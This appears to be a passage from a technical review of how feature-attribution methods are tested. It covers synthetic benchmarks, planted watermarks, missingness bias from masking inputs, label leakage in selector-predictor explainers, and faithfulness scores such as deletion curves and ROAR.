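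*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the benchmark to nonlinear problems. Its datasets of 40,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures called tetrominoes. In the linear problem, one of the two shapes is added to the background at a fixed position. In one nonlinear problem, the shape multiplies the background instead. In another, the shape's position and rotation vary. In the last, each image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether they match (both bright or both dark) or differ. This is an exclusive-or problem, so no single pixel is associated with the class, but Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both shapes as important because the two shapes together determine the class.

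They tested 16 methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so a model can use background pixels to cancel noise in the shape. In most cases, smoothing reduced the agreement between the attributions and the key, as the suppressor argument predicts. No method was best in every case, and PatternNet did worse when the shapes moved.

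A simple edge-detection filter did better than nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and the exclusive-or problem with smoothed backgrounds. The filter uses only the image, so it can't reveal anything about the model. It probably did well because most of the edges in an image with a smooth background belong to the tetromino. A method can therefore score well on this kind of test by finding conspicuous shapes.

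Models with similar accuracy also received different scores. For moving shapes on smoothed noise, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the CNN 100%, but some methods matched the key much better on the CNN. The attributions may still be correct, because the fully connected network may rely more on the background. One of the metrics, the share of total credit that falls anywhere on the key, allows for models that use only part of a shape, but not for models that use pixels outside the key.

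### Watermarks and other artifacts

Comparing explanations of the same images across models that learned different things can separate the model's effect on an explanation from the image's. *Feature salience* did this with CNNs that distinguish cats from dogs, using three versions of the training data. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on no images in the third.

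The first group of models clearly used the watermark. The probability that they ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common in both classes. Faithful attributions should therefore assign more importance to the watermark in these models than in the others, but those from five methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, hardly did. The measure was the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variance in this ratio, while the watermark's relation to the class in training explained at most 3%.

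Giving the watermark some credit is correct even for the models that never saw one in training, because watermarks affected them too. Their performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark. But the scores barely separated these models from the ones that rely on the watermark, so a user would have trouble telling from the scores whether a model has learned a shortcut.

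Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, forced their models to use the planted feature. They kept each image's original label with probability $r$ and otherwise switched it to the other class. A model that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=\tfrac12$ the labels are random. If an artifact then appears only on images with a positive label, any model with high accuracy must be using it. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 CNNs on pairs of similar bird species with one of five artifacts: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. In 70% of the runs, accuracy was above 95%, so an attribution method should have given almost all of the credit to the area of the artifact.

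None of the five methods tested (SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME) consistently credited the correct areas. SHAP did best, on average placing 69% of the credit in areas that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would place 40%. Watermarks were often easier to detect when present than when absent. Absence matters because a model can classify an image as negative when it finds no watermark, so the correct areas include the place where the watermark would have been. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks that were easier to see, although people most need help with the ones they would otherwise miss.

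When $r$ is above one half, the bird itself carries some information about the label, so the correct attribution is known only as a range. Zhou and colleagues treat the artifact and the rest of the image as two players who share the gain in accuracy over guessing. A model that uses only the rest of the image can't exceed an accuracy of $r$, so the artifact's Shapley share in a perfect classifier is at least $1.5-r$, or 70% when $r=0.8$. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its scores for the other artifacts showed no such trend.

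The same paper tests attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a sentence. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%. The network mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation before it computes the weights, so attention to "beer" may carry information about the article before it. This makes attention a poor guide to which words matter, even if the attention mechanism is working properly.

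Rationale models select a few words and pass only those to a classifier. They found the articles almost perfectly in this test. But when only half of each review had informative articles, a version trained by reinforcement learning missed some of them and selected uninformative ones from the other half.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a CNN by hand to remove the remaining doubt about what the model uses. The network reports which of several target colours covers the most pixels. For a target colour $(R,G,B)$ and a pixel $(r,g,b)$, it computes

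$$\max\bigl(0,\;I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr)$$

where each $I$ is 1 if that component matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only when all three match, and later layers add up the matches. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable in scale to a small trained network. Pixels of a target colour count towards their own class and against the others, and the background doesn't count.

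A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. This score combines the share of credit that falls on relevant pixels with how fully those pixels receive credit. DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of its scores, but failed when it had to distinguish pixels that count for a class from those that count against it. LIME's user chooses how to divide the image into superpixels, and LIME failed with one standard way of doing this and passed with two others.

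Integrated Gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background, a very dark grey. This is partly because replacing background pixels with an identical baseline changes nothing, so both methods must give those pixels a score of zero. The comparison still shows that a small error in the baseline can decide whether a method passes, and a user explaining a photograph has no true background to choose.

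*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a more recent collection of hand-built models, separates the possible causes of failure. It pairs small networks with datasets that each isolate one kind of behaviour, like unit tests in software. In one network, a categorical feature switches the weight of a numerical feature between two values. In another, a feature matters when it is zero, as a heart rate of zero would to a doctor. A method that multiplies by the distance from a zero baseline gives that feature a score of zero. In a third, some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they don't affect the probabilities. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements one of the methods.

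Knowing every weight in a network doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect among features. Lee and colleagues test attribution methods on a logical AND and score them by squared distance from a target attribution, so a method that divides the effect differently can score worse without misrepresenting the network.

### Patches generated from a trained network

Researchers can also plant a known answer in an ordinary trained network without changing its weights. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in a small patch until the network responded in a chosen way.

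The null test uses one generated patch that raises the score of class A and another that raises the score of class B but leaves A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. An explanation of A should give the second patch no credit. Another test uses a single patch that affects only A and checks whether the explanations of A and B both highlight it. The saturation test uses two patches, either of which produces the same output for A as both together, like $b$ and $c$ in $4\max(b,c)$. Its score is the correlation, across images, between the credit given to one patch and the credit given to the other.

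| Method | Null patch (lower is better) | Same patch for A and B (lower is better) | Saturation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.05 | 0.76 | −0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. When either of two patches is sufficient on its own, selecting one is enough, which explains the method's low saturation score. The result correctly identifies sufficient features, but it could mislead someone who wants to know everything the model responds to.

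Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient, has the best saturation score, but it also gives credit to null patches and highlights the same patch for both classes. It seems to score well because it responds to any visible pattern, whether or not the model relies on it. Khakzar and colleagues warn against reading the saturation results without the other tests. Correlation is also an imperfect measure of equal credit, because two patches that always receive credit in a ratio of three to one have a correlation of 1.

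The null test also suits some methods better than others. The patch is null in the sense that replacing all of it with noise doesn't change the output for A, but small changes to its pixels could still affect that output. The gradient's poor score is therefore a reason not to use it to judge what removing a feature would do, but it doesn't show that the gradient measures the slope incorrectly.

### Learned gates and retraining

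Some networks have gates that multiply each feature by a learned weight between 0 and 1, which serves as an importance score. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) compared such weights with the effect of retraining a model without each feature in turn. EEG records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The signals in this study came from a mathematical model of interacting groups of neurons, and the network had to recover four of that model's parameters from seven summary features of the signal.

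Each feature's gate score was its weight times its absolute value, averaged over the data. Its ablation score was the drop in $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the true parameters that the estimates capture) after retraining without the feature. The figures are averages over nine random seeds, and the ranks are for the version with independent gates.

| Feature | Loss in $R^2$ | Rank by ablation | Rank by gate |
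|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 |

The two orders had a rank correlation of −0.61, or −0.56 when the gates competed for a fixed total weight. Poor performance doesn't explain the disagreement, since the average $R^2$ was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with independent gates and 0.761 with competing ones. When Deshmukh and colleagues used the gate weights alone, the correlations were weaker but still negative, at −0.30 and −0.21.

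They did not establish what the gates measure. One known difficulty is that later layers can undo a gate's scaling. A gate weight of 0.1 followed by a multiplication by 10 has the same effect as a gate weight of 1, so a small weight doesn't imply the network makes little use of the feature.

The reference answer here is also less reliable than in the other tests because it comes from ablation, which underrates redundant features. Dominant frequency may rank low because Hjorth mobility, also related to frequency, contains much of the same information. This redundancy could explain part of the disagreement, but not why the gates gave so little weight to total signal power, which the other features could not replace.

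### From planted answers to ordinary models

Zhang and colleagues point out that a single failure refutes the claim that a method works on every model, while a pass shows only that it works on the model tested. How far either result applies to ordinary models depends on how similar they are to the one tested.

Recent benchmarks still often take the correct attribution from how the data were made, on the assumption that the model has learned to use the same features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and counts the whole shape as the correct attribution. But a network may recognise a square by its corners, or use the background to cancel noise. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on tables with 20 features, 15 of them noise in the linear version, and takes the correct scores from the weights that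 generated the labels. The network trained on the linear version got 92.1% of test cases right, but it may have learned different weights. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), two classes contain the same wave, which lasts for 20% of the time steps in one class and 40% in the other. The whole wave counts as the correct attribution, but a network could separate the classes by checking only the part where they differ.

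There is less evidence on current architectures. Zhang and colleagues left out transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models. Lee and colleagues included vision transformers and large language models, but tested them with shapes on textured backgrounds and trigger phrases in text, so these tests again depend on what the model learned. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight image models, including CNNs and several kinds of transformer. Methods in the Grad-CAM family had limited robustness on transformers in which every part of the image can attend to every other part, so Grad-CAM's good results in the patch tests may not carry over to these models.

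Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to explain a real model. The test is to train a similar model that must use a known feature, then check whether the method finds that feature. The architecture and most of the data stay the same, so the result is more relevant than one from a general benchmark. The known feature should be about as hard to see as the artifacts that worry the user, since a method that finds a large watermark may miss a faint one.

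## What masking does to a model's predictions

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP all assume that a model's output for a masked input shows how the model responds to the remaining features. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm. When the researchers blacked out part of the image, the prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they covered. The prediction was wrong even when they covered the least relevant patches. Covering random patches produced "crossword puzzle", a label that fits the pattern of black squares but not the flatworm.

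Whatever replaces the hidden part of an image may itself be evidence for some class, as black squares are for a crossword. The masked image may also be so unlike the training data that the network's response to it is arbitrary. With other kinds of masking, some of the hidden information may remain, or the mask's outline may reveal what it covers.

### What the stand-in and the outline add

Covering an object with black or grey can bias a model's prediction towards classes that are often those colours. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) masked the main object in each of many photographs. When the mask was black, ResNet-50 often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee eater as a kite or a vulture. The mask's colour can also favour the right class. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks are usually grey, so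 masking them in those colours reduced accuracy less than it should have.

Sound has no neutral stand-in either. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced each of 1,100 whole clips with zeros, with the clip's average loudness at each frequency, and with random noise, and recorded the outputs of three classifiers. One classifier, a transformer, labeled the zeros "silence" every time, the averages "mains hum" for 857 clips, and the noise "white noise" for 969. Another classifier's top class for the zeros was "music".

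They then masked about half of each clip at a time. A classifier gives each clip 527 class scores, and a straight line connects the scores for the fully masked clip to those for the original. If masking only removed evidence evenly, the scores for a half-masked clip would fall about halfway along that line. Instead, the scores also moved sideways, off the line, and this sideways part was 41% to 77% as long as the whole movement. An attribution method that uses only one class score can't detect it. Some of the sideways movement may be legitimate, since hiding half of a clip with speech and a barking dog should change the balance between the two. But its direction also depended on the stand-in used for the masked parts, which the content of the clips doesn't explain.

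Two of the classifiers differed only in that one had trained on clips with zeroed-out blocks. This training roughly halved how much the sideways movement varied within a clip when zeros were the stand-in, but made very little difference with the other two stand-ins. Unfamiliar input is therefore part of the problem, and training a model on one stand-in doesn't solve it for another.

The arrangement of the masked areas matters as well. Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out more and more of each image and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole process, from nothing masked to everything masked:

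| Order of removal | Irregular segments | Square patches |
|---|---|---|
| Least salient first | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Random | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Most salient first | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Removing the most salient regions first does the most damage when the regions are irregular segments that follow the image's contours, but random removal does more damage when they are square patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient patches tend to lie next to each other, whereas randomly removed ones are scattered and resemble a maze or a crossword. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that random masking sometimes hurt accuracy severely on a 56-by-56 grid compared with a 16-by-16 one.

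Less disruptive replacements for the masked pixels avoid some of this but hide less. Jain and colleagues found that blurring the masked regions reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not eliminate it, and they could still roughly tell by eye what was in a completely blurred image. Filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model has a similar weakness. If the mask covers a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout, and the score for the snout will then be close to zero because the image still contains one.

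A mask cut exactly to the shape of an object can reveal what the object is. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared the intact mask with a version cut into quarters, with each quarter moved to the opposite corner. Both cover the same area in the same colour, but only the intact mask shows the outline. The rearranged mask also leaves parts of the object visible, so accuracy should be higher with it. But with T-shirts, the network could do better when a shirt-shaped patch hid the whole shirt than when part of the shirt was showing. Training on images with grey patches made the network much more robust to grey masks, but it still seemed to use the outline for sunglasses and megaliths. More training with masks doesn't remove this problem, because the outline is informative about the object.

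### Measuring missingness bias

Missingness bias, the systematic shift in predictions that masking causes, has a standard measure. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked inputs, with each feature masked at random with a fixed probability. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$D=\sum_c q_c\,\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

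$D$ is zero if masking leaves the share of inputs assigned to each class unchanged. If a model assigns half of the clean inputs to each of two classes but 90% of the masked inputs to one of them, $D$ is 0.37 with natural logarithms.

When all $K$ classes are equally common among the clean predictions, $D$ equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of the masked predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes, and Jain and colleagues used it to track the bias. When they blacked out random patches covering half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and the entropy fell sharply.

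$D$ can be zero even when masking changes every prediction. This happens if masking turns every "cat" into "dog" and every "dog" into "cat", and the two are equally common. $D$ can also be large without any fault in the model. For example, when a mask covers a tumour, "healthy" may be the best prediction from the rest of the image.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a classifier built from a vision transformer adapted to brain scans. It correctly answered "tumour" for a full scan, and also when it received only some of the relevant patches. When they instead blacked out irrelevant patches, leaving the tumour visible, the answer changed to "healthy". The shift towards "healthy" was systematic, and it persisted when they spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

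A simple example shows how this affects an attribution. Suppose a scan has 196 patches, one of which contains the tumour. The log-odds of "tumour" are 3 if that patch is visible and $-3$ if it isn't, and every masked patch, whatever it contains, lowers them by another 0.1. In the full scan, masking the tumour patch reduces the probability of "tumour" from 0.95 to 0.04. With 98 other patches already masked, the probability is only 0.001, so masking the tumour patch can't reduce it by more than that. Methods such as LIME mask many patches at once, so they would mostly sample inputs like the second one, and on the probability scale the tumour would hardly seem to matter. On the log-odds scale its effect would still be large, but every patch without tumour would get a positive score of 0.1. Something like this may have happened with the real scans. After Sridhar and colleagues corrected the classifier's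 outputs with a method called MCal, LIME tended to give less credit to patches at the border.

An audit that relies on masking alone is unsafe because a model can behave differently on masked inputs than on real ones, by accident or by design.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A CNN's filters need a value at every position in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could delete the tokens of the masked patches instead of choosing replacement values for the masked pixels.

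They compared the two approaches on 10,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 with blacked-out patches and ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, with dropped tokens. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones, judged by how close the two class names are in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. ViT-S kept most of its predictions much longer, and those that changed usually changed to a related class. Its predictions also stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. Using the average colour or random colours instead of black gave similar results for ResNet-50.

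These differences carried over to the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight colours for the masked patches and compared the top-scoring patches for each pair of colours. The lists agreed barely more than random lists would. ViT-S's explanations could not vary with colour because its masked patches were dropped rather than filled in. For each network, they then removed the top patches according to four explanations: the network's own, one from a copy trained with another random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. For ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. For ViT-S, removing patches according to its own explanation changed the predictions fastest, followed by its copy's explanation.

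Dropping tokens accounts for only part of ViT-S's advantage over ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S as well, it had more missingness bias than with dropped tokens, but still much less than ResNet-50. Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out made it far more stable, and its own LIME explanation then did better than the other three. But explanations of a retrained network may not apply to the original. The brain-scan classifier, also a transformer, was clearly biased when patches were blacked out.

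Stable predictions are not always desirable, either. In another test, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still detected the same remaining objects. The transformer's predictions changed less. That is a good sign if they never depended on the people, but a network that had learned to infer a surfboard from a surfer should change its prediction when the surfer is removed.

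*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and claims that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. Two points count against this. First, the remaining tokens keep their positions, so the missing positions still show the mask's outline, which a transformer could in principle use. Second, a model can accept missing values and still respond to them in a biased way. XGBoost can process a table with gaps, but on two medical datasets Sridhar and colleagues found more bias when XGBoost handled the gaps itself than when they filled them with averages.

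Researchers still use several methods to remove part of an input. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six of them on a model that answers questions about images: black, grey and blurred patches, two substitute tokens, and attention masking, which stops the rest of the network from reading a token. The paper favors attention masking, arguing that black pixels still carry information.

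### When the choice of mask encodes the answer

Some methods train a network to do the masking. A selector takes the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises large selections, so the selected features should be the important ones. Rationale models, which found the planted articles in the beer reviews, work this way.

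Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that when the selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can pass the label to the predictor through its choice of features. They applied a method called L2X to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let the selector choose one pixel out of 784. The predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time. A single pixel's value holds too little information for that, so the predictor relies on the pixel's position. The selector works out the digit from the full image and picks a particular pixel for each digit, and the predictor learns which pixel stands for which digit. The paper also proves that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such training never selects more than one feature.

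"Have We Learned to Explain?" introduces EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random masks, to detect when an explanation's masks encode the prediction. The random masks don't depend on the image, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from them.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

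On L2X's selections, EVAL-X's accuracy drops to about the level of guessing. INVASE, like L2X, trains its selector and predictor together. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed, instead trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and this gives it an advantage in the comparison. The random masks keep about half of the pixels, so EVAL-X's training included almost no images reduced to a single pixel, and some of its errors on L2X's selections may come from that. Training a new predictor on the selector's own masks would fix this but defeat the purpose of the test, because the new predictor could learn the same code.

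Leakage can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, images of the heart best predict whether the patient will survive. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pick the heart images in the first case and the X-ray in the second. Its choice then encodes whether troponin was abnormal, so the predictor can use that information even though the selector leaves troponin out.

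Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, prove a more general result about what they call switch features. A switch feature affects the outcome only through the range its value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea otherwise, so temperature matters every day. Let $S(x)$ be the set of selected features and $z$ the masked input, in which a fixed symbol replaces everything else. Training minimises

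$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(Y\mid x)\,\|\,q(Y\mid z)\bigr)+\lambda\,|S(x)|\Bigr]$$

The first term is the error of the predictor $q$, and the second is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each selected feature. Suppose a pair of networks always selects temperature. If the selector instead omits temperature on warm days, and the predictor treats a missing temperature as "warm", the predictions stay the same because they depend only on the temperature's range. But the selector picks one fewer feature on warm days, which lowers the total by $\lambda$ times the share of warm days. A pair that always selects temperature is therefore never the best solution.

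If 70% of days are warm, this trick leaves temperature out of 70% of the explanations. In general, the networks can omit a switch feature at least as often as its value falls in its most common range. The theorem proves that such a solution exists, but training may not find it. In the experiments, the switch feature was equally likely to be above or below its threshold, so the trick would hide it half the time. INVASE selected it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the relevant features. Adding the switch feature back to its selections would have raised that share to almost 100%, so it missed few other relevant features.

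Ellinson and colleagues replace the fixed symbol with random values from the data, and their method found the switch feature in a median of 100% of cases. They also argue that leakage is impossible if the random values fit the remaining features. In their argument, the set of masked features is fixed, but a selector chooses it by looking at the data. If the selector masks temperature only on warm days, every cold day keeps its true value, so a warm value in the predictor's input can only come from a warm day. The code is much less reliable than with a fixed symbol, because a warm day that receives a cold value looks like a cold day.

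### Masking inside a network

Researchers also mask a network's internal units to find out what each one does. A unit's activation is the number it passes on for a given input. Researchers commonly replace it with zero, the unit's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input (a resampled activation).

These stand-ins can produce different results for the same unit. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, and the output simply adds it to other terms. Setting it to zero changes the output by about 10, although the unit's contribution differs by at most 2 between any two inputs. Setting it to its average of 10 changes the output by at most 1. But the average can also be a value that never occurs. If a unit's activation is 1 half the time and $-1$ the other half, and the next layer squares it, the result is 1 for every real input. Replacing the activation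 with its average, 0, changes that result to 0, while resampling leaves it at 1. But resampling, like marginal filling, can combine activations that never occur together.

Some units also matter because the network can't run properly without them. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* masks image tokens inside vision transformers by setting other tokens' attention to them to zero.

The paper, published in 2025, leaves out the class token and the registers because masking them makes accuracy collapse. The class token gathers information for the final prediction, and the registers are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Such a collapse shows that the network depends on a token, but not what information the token carried for a particular image.

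Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two units do the same job, masking either one changes little, just as removing $b$ or $c$ from $4\max(b,c)$ does. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, looked for this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. The units were components found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. Kendiukhov set these components to zero one at a time, in pairs and in threes, and measured the effect on components in a later layer. The joint effect of a pair averaged 0.74 of the sum of the two separate effects, and for three components from the same biological pathway the figure was 0.59. Only 7 of 5,000 joint effects were larger than the sum.

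These ratios may overstate the redundancy. Kendiukhov measured the effects of single components as Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by its standard deviation. If the joint effects are in the same unit, $n$ equal and independent effects would produce a ratio of

$$\frac{n\mu/(\sqrt n\,\sigma)}{n\,(\mu/\sigma)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\mu$ is the average change from one component and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. That is 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for threes, close to the observed figures without any redundancy at all. A group of three that mixed two pathways, where one would expect less overlap, had a ratio of 0.56. Better evidence for redundancy comes from some of the groups within a single pathway, in which zeroing the third component after the other two had a median effect of only about 0.01.

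Testing thoroughly for redundancy takes a lot of computation. The layer that Kendiukhov studied has 4,065 active components, which form more than 8 million pairs and 11 billion groups of three. The experiment covered eight of those groups of three.

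## Scores that measure faithfulness by removal, and tests of those scores

Researchers use masking to grade attributions as well as to compute them. They mask features in order of their scores, record the model's output at each step, and treat a rapid drop in that output as evidence that the scores are right. Any effect the mask itself has on the predictions therefore also affects the grade.

### Deletion and insertion curves

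Rank the features by score. Let $x_{-k}$ be the input with the top $k$ features masked, and $x_{+k}$ the input with everything except the top $k$ masked. The deletion and insertion scores are the average heights of two curves:

$$\text{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f(x_{-k}),\qquad \text{Ins}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f(x_{+k})$$

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Take $f=3x_1+2x_2+x_3$ at the input $(1,2,5)$, with a baseline of 0, so that the output is 12. Gradient times input gives $(3,4,5)$, so deletion starts with $x_3$ and the output falls to 7, 3 and 0, an average of 3.3. The gradient alone gives $(3,2,1)$, which reverses the order, and the output falls to 9, 5 and 0, an average of 4.7. For insertion, the output rises to 5, 9 and 12 with gradient times input and to 3, 7 and 12 with the gradient, so gradient times input does better on both scores.

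Deletion can remove the top features first (MoRF, most relevant first) or the bottom features first (LeRF, least relevant first). Under LeRF, the output should stay high for as long as possible. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that LeRF deletion and ordinary insertion are equivalent if the curve covers every feature, because inserting the top $k$ features leaves the bottom $d-k$ masked. They differ in practice because researchers often use black pixels for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Some also stop early, as Gevaert and colleagues do by masking at most 15% of the pixels to limit how far the images stray from the training data.

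The curves depend only on the order of the features, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. Two other scores use the values. Faithfulness correlation draws random sets $S$ of a fixed size and correlates the sum of their scores with the fall in output when they are missing:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}a_i,\;f(x)-f(x_{\bar S})\Bigr)$$

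Infidelity subtracts a random perturbation $p$ from the input and measures how badly the scores predict the change in output:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Bigl(\sum_i a_ip_i-\bigl(f(x)-f(x-p)\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

In the linear example, the gradient has an infidelity of zero, because $3p_1+2p_2+p_3$ is the true change for any $p$. Gradient times input does badly because it predicts a change of $5\times5=25$ when $p$ removes $x_3$, and the true change is 5. Infidelity and the deletion curve therefore rank the two explanations in opposite orders.

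Which scores have the lowest infidelity also depends on how the perturbation $p$ is chosen. For the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, the leave-one-out scores, $(1,1)$, have zero infidelity if $p$ always removes one feature, and the Shapley values, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, have zero infidelity if $p$ always removes both. If $p$ is equally likely to remove the first feature, the second or both, the scores with the lowest infidelity are $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, which neither method gives.

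Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They prove that infidelity and two scores common in language research, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can each reverse the others' rankings. In their view, faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and the rest has to be decided from the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice US lenders must send rejected applicants to explain the principal reasons for the decision. It lists only a few reasons, so the order of the remaining features hardly matters, although that order affects a full deletion curve.

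### Retraining after removal

A model's output can fall after masking because the model has lost information or because the masked image is unlike the images it was trained on. To separate the two, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces a top fraction (such as 30%) with a fixed value, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on masked images, they are no longer out-of-distribution. A large loss of accuracy counts in favour of the attribution.

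The retraining in ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and level of removal, so comparing ten methods at nine levels would take 450 training runs. ROAR also needs attributions for all the training images, whereas a deletion curve needs them only for a sample of test images.

The main problem is that the attributions describe the original network, but accuracy is measured on a retrained one. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical and the model is $f=x_1$. A correct attribution gives $x_1$ all the credit, but after $x_1$ is removed, a retrained model can use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so the test rates the correct attribution as worthless. The original paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it measures what information the data contain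 rather than what the model used.

Retrained accuracy can also misstate how much information is left in the original features. Li and colleagues masked 70% of the pixels in each image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One version masked a central circle that covered the object. The other masked the centre and a small region at the edge, whose position depended on the class. Both versions removed the informative part of the image, but retrained networks reached 66% accuracy on the first and 88% on the second. In the second version, the network had learned to infer the class from the position of the mask, much as the predictor in L2X infers a digit from the position of a single pixel.

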